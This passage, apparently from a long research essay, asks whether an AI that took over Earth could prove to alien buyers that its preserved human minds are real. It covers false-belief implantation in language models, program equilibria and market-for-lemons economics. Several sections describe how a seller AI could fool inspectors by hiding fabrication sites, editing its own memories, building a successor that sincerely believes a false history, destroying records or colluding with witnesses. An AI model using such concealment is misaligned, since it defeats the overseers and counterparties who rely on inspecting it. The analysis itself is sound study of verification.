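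This method would work better for Inês than for Marta. The seller could save copies of Inês throughout her simulated life and let the buyer rerun any week of it. Nobody saved copies of Marta as she grew up, and the world she lived in is gone. So a seller could provide good evidence that a mind came from a simulation but has no similar way to show that one came from Earth.

### What sincere belief is worth

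Marta is certain that she drove a bus in Porto, and Inês is just as certain of her own life there. If nearly every real mind and nearly every competent fabrication would sincerely claim to come from Earth, the claim has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Marta can't tell whether she is real by searching her memory either. If she learned how easily the seller could have invented her, she would have little reason to be more confident than the buyer.

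Researchers can already give AI models false beliefs that hold up under questioning. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained a language model on about 40,000 invented documents that presented a false claim as true, such as that people normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The model used the false temperature when it wrote code for an oven. It usually kept such beliefs even after being told that it had just been trained on something false, and after four rounds of argument with another AI. In a separate test, giving a reasoning model more time to think made almost no difference.

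Slocum and colleagues also looked inside a smaller model for a signal that could separate implanted falsehoods from truths. They found one for most of the false claims, including blatant ones such as gravity following an inverse cube law. But it missed all the false claims about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five about recent events before then. An implanted belief is easiest to detect when it contradicts the rest of what the mind knows. A seller who invents a whole mind can avoid such contradictions by building all its knowledge around the false history.

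In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), Sutradhar and Roger trained a single model to believe any claim placed in a special tag. After training on 10,000 false claims, the model acted on new false claims in 86% of its answers to simple questions, up from 9% before training. Sutradhar and Roger then translated the model's internal activity into words and looked for terms like "false" and "wrong". These appeared often when the original model read a false claim, but hardly ever when the trained model did. However, the trained model gave in to persistent challenges more often than models trained on one claim each.

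Editing can also make a mind take responsibility for something it never chose. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers put an unrelated word into a model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model normally called the word an accident, but it called the word intentional when the researchers had also inserted the matching concept into its earlier internal activity. A seller that had edited Marta's opinions might likewise leave her sure that she had always held them. Language models are very different from human brains, but a seller that can build a human mind could presumably edit one at least as effectively.

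### Reading the seller's code and memory

The seller knows where the minds came from, so the buyer might ask to inspect the seller instead. Game theorists have studied what programs can achieve when they can read each other. Suppose the seller would rather send fakes whether or not the buyer pays, and the buyer would rather keep its money whatever the seller sends. Then, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, both cheat even though both would prefer an honest sale.

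Each side could hand the decision to a program that can read the other side's program. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither side could do better by submitting a different program. The simplest cooperative program cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. That is enough for an honest deal, but *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that it is very fragile, because adding an irrelevant comment to one copy makes the other defect.

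A sturdier program cooperates if it finds a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate, and otherwise defects. Two copies of it cooperate if the limit is large enough, even though each seems to need the other's cooperation to be proved first. By Löb's theorem in logic, a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself. Here, a proof that both programs cooperate would make them cooperate, so such a proof exists. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) found a series of similarly surprising results in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, which suggests that even complete access to another agent's code does not make its behaviour obvious.

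With enough access, a buyer might prove that the seller will answer truthfully according to its own records and will send the file that those records list as genuine. The buyer could then ask whether a file is genuine. But the proof would cover only what the seller's program does, so if the records are wrong, the file may not have come from Earth.

#### Hidden parts

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti et al., 2026) extends the theory to agents that can see only part of each other. An agent has "undetectable deviations" if, in any situation, it could swap its program for one that does whatever it likes but looks the same to the other side. The paper proves that if both sides can do this, the only stable outcomes in which neither side randomizes are the ones the game would have without transparency. In this sale, the seller would send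 fakes and the buyer would refuse to pay. Testing the seller's behaviour solves the problem only if the seller can't tell a test from a real sale.

The seller would have plenty of places to hide things. Hanson and colleagues' lowest estimate puts its territory at about 370 million light-years across, so a question sent from one side to the other would take at least 740 million years to get an answer. The part that negotiates might know nothing about a workshop for inventing minds in a distant galaxy. Even the part that buyers could inspect might be hard to understand. Marcellino objects in *Joey Marcellino's Shortform* that a superintelligence's "source code" is likely to be a neural network, for which proofs about behaviour may be impractical. Someone replied that this may not hold for later superintelligences, which might have redesigned themselves.

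Wei Dai (2008), in the mailing-list post *trade or merge?*, suggested that two AIs that want to cooperate could jointly build a third and transfer everything they own to it. Each would have to check the new AI only during construction, which Dai thought much easier than proving what code an existing AI runs. A buyer and seller could build an honest witness in the same way. The buyer could be sure that the witness had no hidden parts, but its memories of Earth would still have to come from the seller.

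#### False memories

A dishonest seller could edit its own memories, or it could build a successor that believes a false history and then delete itself. The successor would remember scanning Marta and would pass any test of honesty, because it would be saying what it believed. It could keep all the seller's goals, since only its beliefs about the archive would need to change. It could even prove that it would never deceive a customer.

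The seller would also have to destroy any records of the fabrication. If it changed its plans suddenly, traces might remain in old logs, in copies that had already left for other galaxies, or in the equipment itself. But a seller that planned for an inspection from the start could invent the minds at one isolated site, destroy the site, and send out only probes that had never carried any record of the fabrication. Erasing a memory gives off heat, but that heat escapes into space at the speed of light, so no inspector could catch up with it.

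#### Weaker and equal buyers

A buyer much weaker than the seller could still use an interactive proof to check a mathematical claim about the seller's code. But the buyer would have trouble confirming that the seller actually ran that code, or recognizing a planted memory. *Trust but Verify* (2026) tests this kind of questioning with language models and reports strong results on chemistry and physics questions, where the verifier knew enough to keep challenging the answers. A weak buyer might know too little about how a superintelligence works to know what to ask next.

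A buyer equal to the seller could understand the seller's design and search the seller's memory for signs of editing. To test its methods, it could fabricate minds and hide the evidence from its own inspectors. It would also have more to bargain with, because it could let the seller inspect it in return. But no buyer, however intelligent, could recover information that has left no trace.

Suppose an honest seller always passes inspection, and the buyer starts out 20% confident that this seller is honest. If the buyer is weak and expects to expose one fabricator in ten, a clean inspection would raise its confidence to only 22%. If it is as capable as the seller and expects to expose eight in ten, its confidence would rise to 56%. Even then, it would have to guess how many fabricators had prepared for the inspection.

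### Other witnesses

Another party might know something about Earth that the seller can't edit. This could be a rival AI that escaped before the takeover, although it would have needed a very fast ship. If the rival had a year's head start and the seller chased it at 99% of the speed of light, the seller would catch it in about a year if it travelled at half the speed of light, and in about 98 years if it travelled at 98%. The seller would never catch a rival that matched its speed.

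The other possibility is a civilization that met the seller earlier. Unless it had watched Earth itself, it would know only what the seller had told or sold it. It could still check whether the seller's story had changed. If it had bought a copy of Marta, the buyer could compare the two copies to see whether the seller had edited her between the sales. The buyer would also learn that its own copy wasn't exclusive.

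A witness's endorsement is stronger evidence that the minds are real if the witness is hard to corrupt. Suppose that an honest witness would know the truth, and that there is a 10% chance that a witness would lie for a fabricating seller. One endorsement then has a likelihood ratio of 10, which raises the buyer's estimate of the probability that the minds are real from 20% to 71%. A second endorsement raises the combined ratio to 100 and the estimate to 96%, provided that the witnesses' chances of being corrupt are independent. But if there is a 5% chance that all the witnesses belong to one conspiracy, no number of endorsements can raise the ratio above 20 or the estimate above 83%.

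Witnesses who compete with each other could still conspire. *A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs* compares humans to the leader of a developing country negotiating with industrial nations. The nations compete, but they communicate and bargain faster than the leader can, so they can still coordinate against the country. A weak alien buyer could be in the same position.

Openness can make this worse. In Duclaux and colleagues' experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual cooperation stood for collusion, agents that could see more of each other could sustain more cooperation, and they settled on it more often when successful programs spread through a population. A seller and a rival that can read each other's code could therefore each make sure the other would stick to a false story. The seller could offer the rival a share of the price. A rival with real minds of its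 own to sell would have a reason to expose fakes, but also to call genuine minds fake.

For mathematical claims, a single honest witness can be enough. Ben-Or and colleagues mention work by Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz on a verifier that consults several powerful advisers, all but one of whom may be lying. With two advisers, the verifier can settle the same class of problems as in the chess example. When advisers disagree about a calculation, the verifier can narrow the dispute to a step that it can check itself. If one witness says that Marta lived and another says that she didn't, the buyer can resolve the dispute this way only if it leads to something the buyer can observe, such as an old recording of Earth.

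The buyer would do better to ask a rival for data than for a verdict. If the rival left Earth with Marta's medical scans or a list of her passengers, the buyer could question her about details the seller never had. It should get the data before telling either the rival or the seller which minds it plans to check. Distance could help, since a rival 1,000 light-years from the seller would need at least 2,000 years to consult it about an unexpected question. But the two might have shared their archives beforehand.

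## Whether minds of unproven origin would fetch a price

Most of the available tests would leave the buyer unsure. If it began 20% confident that the minds were genuine, it might end at 26% after cross-examining them, or at 56% after searching the memory of a seller no more capable than itself. Economists have found that if only the seller knows the quality of the goods, honest trade can disappear even when both sides would gain from it.

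### The market for lemons

In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), George Akerlof used the example of used cars to explain the problem. Owners know whether their car is a lemon (American slang for a bad car), but buyers can't tell, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. That price is too low for people with good cars, who keep them. The cars still on sale are then worse on average, so buyers offer less, and the owners of fairly good cars drop out too.

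In Akerlof's numerical example, trade stops completely. The quality *x* of cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2. A car is worth *x* to its owner and 1.5*x* to a buyer, so every car should sell. But at a price *p* between 0 and 2, only people whose cars are worth less than *p* will sell. The average quality on offer is *p*/2, which is worth 0.75*p* to a buyer, so nobody will pay *p*. At a price above 2, every owner will sell, but the average car is worth only 1.5 to a buyer. Akerlof concluded that the cost of dishonesty includes both what cheated customers lose and the honest business it drives out.

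Car owners in this example don't choose the quality of their cars, whereas an AI that takes over Earth must choose before it meets any buyer whether to preserve people or fabricate them later. Owners who withdraw good cars from sale still have them, so a higher price would bring those cars back to the market, but it wouldn't bring back people the AI never preserved.

### A worked example

Suppose an original is worth 100 to the buyer and costs the seller 30 to preserve, while a convincing fabrication is worth 10 and costs 1 to make. These numbers are only illustrative, and fabrication might actually cost more than preservation. If the buyer could tell the two apart, selling an original would create a gain of 70 for the buyer and seller to share, and selling a fabrication would create a gain of 9.

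Without a test, the buyer has to pay the same price for a real mind as for a fabricated one. At any price, the seller earns 29 more by fabricating a mind than by supplying a real one. The buyer expects this and offers 10, so the seller earns 9, and a possible gain of 61 per mind is lost.

Now add an imperfect test. Originals pass it with probability *a* and fabrications with probability *b*. The buyer pays 100 for a mind that passes and refuses one that fails. On average, preserving earns the seller 100*a* − 30 and fabricating earns it 100*b* − 1, so preserving pays if

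$$(a-b)\times 100 \ge 29.$$

If originals always pass, the test has to catch only 29% of fabrications. Such a test is weak evidence about any one mind, but it makes fraud less profitable than honesty. (The seller could also sell fabrications openly for 10 and earn 9, so preserving must beat that too. This requires *a* to be at least 0.39, which matters only if fewer than 10% of fabrications pass.)

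The requirement depends heavily on the other numbers. Each row below makes one change to the example and assumes that originals always pass.

| Change to the example | Share of fabrications the test must catch |
|---|---|
| None | 29% |
| Preserving costs 3 instead of 30 | 2% |
| The buyer pays 1,000 for a mind that passes | 2.9% |
| Ten buyers each pay 100 for a copy | 2.9% |
| The buyer pays only 50 | 58% |
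| The seller has a 50% chance of ever meeting a buyer | 59% |
| The seller has a 10% chance of ever meeting a buyer | No test is good enough |

A weak test is enough to make honesty more profitable than fabrication when the extra cost of preserving a real mind is small compared with the price. Selling copies to several buyers has the same effect as a higher price, because the seller pays for preservation only once. A buyer who insists on exclusivity therefore makes honesty less profitable.

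The last two rows account for timing, since only fabrication can be delayed until a buyer appears. If *m* is the chance of meeting a buyer, the 29 in the formula becomes 30/*m* − 1. At *m* = 10% this is 299, which a price of 100 could never cover.

Bargaining could also discourage preservation, because by the time the seller meets a buyer, it has already spent the 30 and can't get it back. If it has only one possible customer, that customer could offer 20 for a mind that both know to be genuine, and the seller would do better to accept than to keep it. An AI that foresaw this would preserve nobody. Even with a perfect test, a seller that expected a price below 39 would earn more by openly selling fabrications. A buyer that wants originals to exist therefore needs sellers to expect it to pay well.

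#### What the buyer must already believe

So far the buyer has paid the full 100 for any mind that passes, which makes sense only if it is sure that such minds are genuine. A buyer who thinks there is a probability *p* that a mind is genuine should pay at most

$$100p + 10(1-p) = 10 + 90p.$$

A less confident buyer pays less for a mind that passes the test, which gives the seller less reason to preserve real minds. The next table applies this to some of the tests described earlier. Its last column shows how confident the buyer must be before testing to make preserving real minds the seller's best choice.

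| Test | Originals that pass | Fabrications that pass | (*a* − *b*) × 100 | Starting confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive of letters and photographs | 99% | 98% | 1 | No level is enough |
| Inspection of the seller by a weak buyer | 100% | 90% | 10 | No level is enough |
| Cross-examination of the minds | 100% | 70% | 30 | About 95% |
| Inspection of the seller by an equal | 100% | 20% | 80 | About 9% |
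| A memorized phrase with a fingerprint sent before the takeover | 90% | 5% | 85 | About 3% |

Cross-examination just meets the threshold of 29, but it can lead to either of two opposite outcomes. Sellers who expect trusting buyers preserve people, which justifies the trust, while sellers who expect suspicion fabricate minds, which justifies the suspicion. Sellers and buyers can't discuss which outcome they prefer, because the seller has to choose before they meet. The two strongest tests mostly avoid this problem, since even a sceptical buyer would pay enough for a mind that passed to make preservation worthwhile.

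### What a missing proof implies

A seller might also offer no proof. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that buyers can learn a lot from this. Suppose there are five equally common kinds of catalogue, in which 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or none of the minds are genuine, and every seller can prove its percentage for free. On the values above, the average mind in these catalogues is worth 100, 77.5, 55, 32.5 or 10 respectively.

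If every seller stayed silent, buyers would pay the average, 55. The sellers with the best two catalogues would do better to show their proof. The other three catalogues are worth 32.5 on average, so the seller whose catalogue is half genuine would show proof too. The last two average about 21, which is too low for the seller whose catalogue is 25% genuine, so that seller would also show proof. Only the seller with no genuine minds would gain nothing by doing so, and buyers could therefore infer that a silent seller has none. Economists call this process unravelling.

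The unravelling argument, that buyers will assume the worst of a seller who shows no proof, works only if the proof is easy to provide and impossible to fake, and if buyers know that the seller has it. A fingerprint of all the seller's records, broadcast soon after the takeover, comes close. Suppose 95% of honest sellers would have sent one, and 50% of fabricators would have invented their people early enough to do the same. A fabricator is then ten times as likely as an honest seller to have sent nothing, so without a broadcast, a buyer's confidence that the minds are real should fall from 20% to 2.4%. If only 10% of honest sellers and 5% of fabricators would have thought of it, confidence falls only to about 19%. Later theorists confirmed that unravelling can stop when buyers don't know whether the seller has any evidence to show.

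A seller's silence is therefore not suspicious when an honest seller would probably have had nothing to show. People may never have broadcast a fingerprint before the takeover, or hundreds of millions of years may have destroyed a preserved brain. The seller may also have kept records for its own research and never imagined that anyone would buy them, so it had no reason to prepare a proof.

An honest seller might also have good evidence it doesn't want to reveal. Letting a neighbour read its memory would expose its defences and its plans for their shared border. The buyer should be more suspicious of a seller that refuses a harmless request, such as committing to its catalogue before questioning begins, because an honest seller has almost nothing to lose by agreeing.

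### Goods that buyers can never judge

Akerlof's car buyers find out what they bought once they have driven the car for a while, but someone who buys Marta could run her for a thousand years and still not know whether she ever drove a bus in Porto. Economists call such a good a credence good, a term Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced in 1973.

*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) distinguishes two kinds of credence goods. With the first, such as car repairs, customers don't know what they need but can tell how well the result works. With the second, such as organic food or tuna from fisheries that spare dolphins, customers know what they want but can't tell whether they got it. Human minds of uncertain origin are the second kind, because a buyer who wanted a real one couldn't tell it from a fabricated one.

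These markets survive even though fraud is common in them. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) describes a study in which one patient who needed no treatment visited 180 Swiss dentists, and 50 of them recommended treatment. People still go to the dentist, partly because risking unnecessary treatment is better than leaving a bad tooth untreated.

#### An experiment on dishonest experts

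Dulleck and colleagues set up an experimental market for a credence good like car repair, with 936 students as sellers and customers. Each group of four sellers and four customers played 16 rounds. A customer was equally likely to have a minor or a serious problem, and only the seller knew which. The seller could provide a cheap treatment, which cost the seller 2, or an expensive one, which cost 6. Either treatment would fix a minor problem, but a serious one needed the expensive treatment. Having the problem fixed was worth 10 to the customer. Sellers set the prices, and anyone who didn't trade in a round received 1.6.

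The experiment tested every combination of four conditions. Liability required the seller to provide a treatment that worked. Verifiability meant the seller could charge only for the treatment it had provided. Reputation let customers recognize sellers they had dealt with before, and competition let them choose among all four sellers. In the simplest version of the market, standard theory predicts no trade if neither liability nor verifiability is present, and perfect efficiency if either is.

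In the table, efficiency is the share of possible gains from trade that participants achieved. The last column shows how often customers with a serious problem got the cheap treatment.

| Conditions | Customers who traded | Efficiency | Serious problems left unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the four | 45% | 18% | 53% |
| Reputation | 63% | 27% | 56% |
| Competition | 73% | 13% | 73% |
| Reputation and competition | 85% | 14% | 64% |
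| Verifiability | 50% | 16% | 60% |
| Liability | 82% | 84% | Impossible |
| Liability and verifiability | 82% | 81% | Impossible |

Liability made a large difference, while verifiability alone made almost none. Reputation brought in more customers but didn't make sellers more honest. Competition lowered prices and increased trade but didn't solve the problem. The market with none of the four conditions did better than theory predicted, partly because 27% of sellers provided the right treatment in every round. Its customers still earned only 1.0 per round on average, so they would have been better off staying out.

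*Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in Economics* (Camerer, Dreber and colleagues, 2016) reports new tests of 18 published results, including the effect of liability, with new participants. Eleven of the results held up, and the effects across all 18 averaged about two thirds of their original size. The exact percentages in the table therefore deserve some caution.

The alien buyer is worse off than these customers, who always learned from their earnings whether the treatment had worked. The buyer gets no such feedback. The experiment's software also enforced liability automatically. Dulleck and colleagues point out that real liability needs someone who can verify the outcome, which is often difficult even in medicine. *Credibility in Credence Goods Markets* (2023) notes that models of credence goods usually assume either liability or verifiability to keep the market from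 breaking down. The sale of human minds seems to offer neither. The buyer also has little reason to expect a misaligned AI to be honest as often as the students were.

### Reputation, guarantees and deposits

Akerlof lists several institutions that make up for uncertain quality, including guarantees and brand names. A brand lets customers retaliate by no longer buying it. He also notes that American chain restaurants are most common on highways between cities, where few customers are local. A traveller may never return to a particular branch but will probably pass another branch of the same chain.

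A seller that meets many civilizations is in a similar position. Suppose it sells copies of one fabricated mind to a series of buyers, and each sale has a 1% chance of exposing the fraud. After exposure, buyers pay 10 instead of 100. With nine buyers, the seller expects to lose more than the 29 it saved by fabricating. If the chance is only 0.01%, the expected loss exceeds 29 only with about 80 buyers. If buyers could never discover the fraud, reputation would have no effect, no matter how many buyers there were.

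This may be why reputation had so little effect in the experiment. Dulleck and colleagues compare their results with earlier experiments by Steffen Huck, Gabriele Lünser and Jean-Robert Tyran, where reputation helped much more. Customers in those earlier experiments always detected cheating. In the Dulleck experiment, some cheating stayed hidden, and customers knew only how a seller had treated them, not other customers.

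News would also take hundreds of millions of years to cross the seller's territory, so the seller could sell to everyone along its borders before buyers on opposite sides had exchanged information.

However, the buyer and seller might deal with each other more than once. If their territories share a border, they could be neighbours for billions of years. The buyer could punish a fraud by refusing other trade or by cooperating less over the border. Exposure would then hurt the seller more, but the buyer would still have to discover the fraud.

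A deposit works in the same way and can be as large as the parties like. Suppose the seller puts up something worth *S* for each mind. It forfeits the deposit with probability *d* if the mind is a fabrication, and with probability *f* if the mind is genuine but the evidence is misleading. If there is no other test, preserving pays when

$$(d-f)\,S \ge 29.$$

With *d* = 5% and *f* = 1%, the deposit must be at least 725, or more than seven times the price. A seller with 100,000 galaxies could presumably afford that. But a larger deposit doesn't help if a fabrication is no more likely than an original to be judged fake on the evidence.

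The parties also need someone to decide whether the seller has forfeited the deposit. A buyer that kept forfeited deposits would profit by calling every mind a fake, so an honest seller would refuse to take part. The parties could remove that temptation by agreeing to destroy forfeited deposits. They could also let a third AI hold the deposit and judge the evidence, if they built it together as Wei Dai suggested.

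A deposit would be most useful if better evidence were on its way. The buyer's old recordings of Earth might be scattered over a territory hundreds of millions of light-years wide, and gathering them could take as many years. The buyer could take the minds at once and leave the deposit in place until the recordings arrived. A refund guarantee would also work if the seller were still willing to pay after such a long wait.

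### Reasons to buy without proof

Lack of proof lowers the price but rarely reduces it to zero. In the worked example, a buyer who is 20% confident that a mind is real would pay up to 28 for it, and one who is sure it is fabricated would still pay 10. A seller that has already preserved people would accept either price if it had no better offer. The low price mainly hurts people when an AI is still deciding whether to preserve them.

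Some buyers would pay nearly the full price for a mind of unproven origin. If a researcher wants minds that behave like humans and has other evidence that they do, a fabrication might be worth 95 to it. The originality premium would be only 5, which is less than the extra cost of preserving, so neither side would gain from preserving people for this buyer, even with a perfect test.

Other buyers might start out confident that the minds are real. A buyer that concludes convincing people are harder to invent than to scan has little reason to suspect fabrication. It might also believe that the seller kept records for reasons unrelated to trade, such as research or a slight concern for its makers. If it were 90% confident that a mind was real, it would pay up to 91 without any test.

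A buyer might also skip the test because each mind is cheap. Suppose the asking price is 25 and the buyer is 20% confident that a mind is original. If it buys without checking, it gains 3 on average. With a perfect test, it would buy only the originals, each worth 75 more than the price, and would gain 20% of 75, or 15, so the test is worth at most 12 per mind. That would not justify an expedition to Earth or a telescope 500 light-years wide to check one bus driver's mind, but it might if the buyer could check eight billion minds that way.

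Altruists could accept a much lower chance that a mind is real. If a buyer values rescuing a real victim of the takeover at 10,000 and a fabrication at nothing, it should pay 28 whenever the chance of a rescue is above 0.28%. An altruist who cares equally about fabricated people needs no proof of origin, as long as the minds are conscious and would be better off in its care.

### Paying for victims who may not be real

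If buyers pay to rescue people of unproven origin, they reward sellers for making more of them. Suppose an altruist sets aside a million units and offers 28 for every mind, enough for about 35,700 minds. A seller that has preserved only 1,000 people from Earth can fabricate the rest for 1 unit each, so only 2.8% of the people rescued come from Earth. If the altruist initially thought each mind had a 20% chance of being from Earth, that estimate is now far too high because the offer led the seller to fabricate more.

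Generous offers also weaken the incentive to preserve anyone. If the buyer pays *u* for minds that fail the test instead of refusing them, the condition for preserving becomes

$$(a-b)(100-u) \ge 29.$$

The test must catch 29% of fabrications when *u* is 0 and originals always pass, and about 40% when *u* is 28. Some originals fail the test by chance. If a buyer pays for minds that fail, out of sympathy for those originals, future sellers are less likely to have any originals to offer.

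How bad this is depends partly on what happens to the fabricated people. If they go on to live good lives with the buyer, the payments have created thousands of happy people as well as the rescues, and some altruists would welcome that. But a seller that profits from pity has a reason to make its minds miserable before the sale, and to keep copies so that it can sell their release again, in which case many people would suffer only because buyers were willing to pay to end it.

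Refusing to pay can also do harm, because if Marta is real, she stays with the seller. The refusal can prevent fabrication only if sellers foresee it, and this seller may have made all its minds long ago. It could still affect what this seller does next, and what other sellers do if they can predict how such buyers behave. An altruist therefore has to weigh the people already in the seller's custody against those who would be created if buyers had a policy of paying.

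A careful altruist could avoid some of the dilemma by offering one fixed sum for the entire archive and every copy, so that the seller would earn nothing by adding more people. The seller could still hide copies, or threaten to start again once it had the money. If people had broadcast a fingerprint of everyone's records before the takeover, the buyer could instead pay per mind, but at most once for each person the fingerprint covered.
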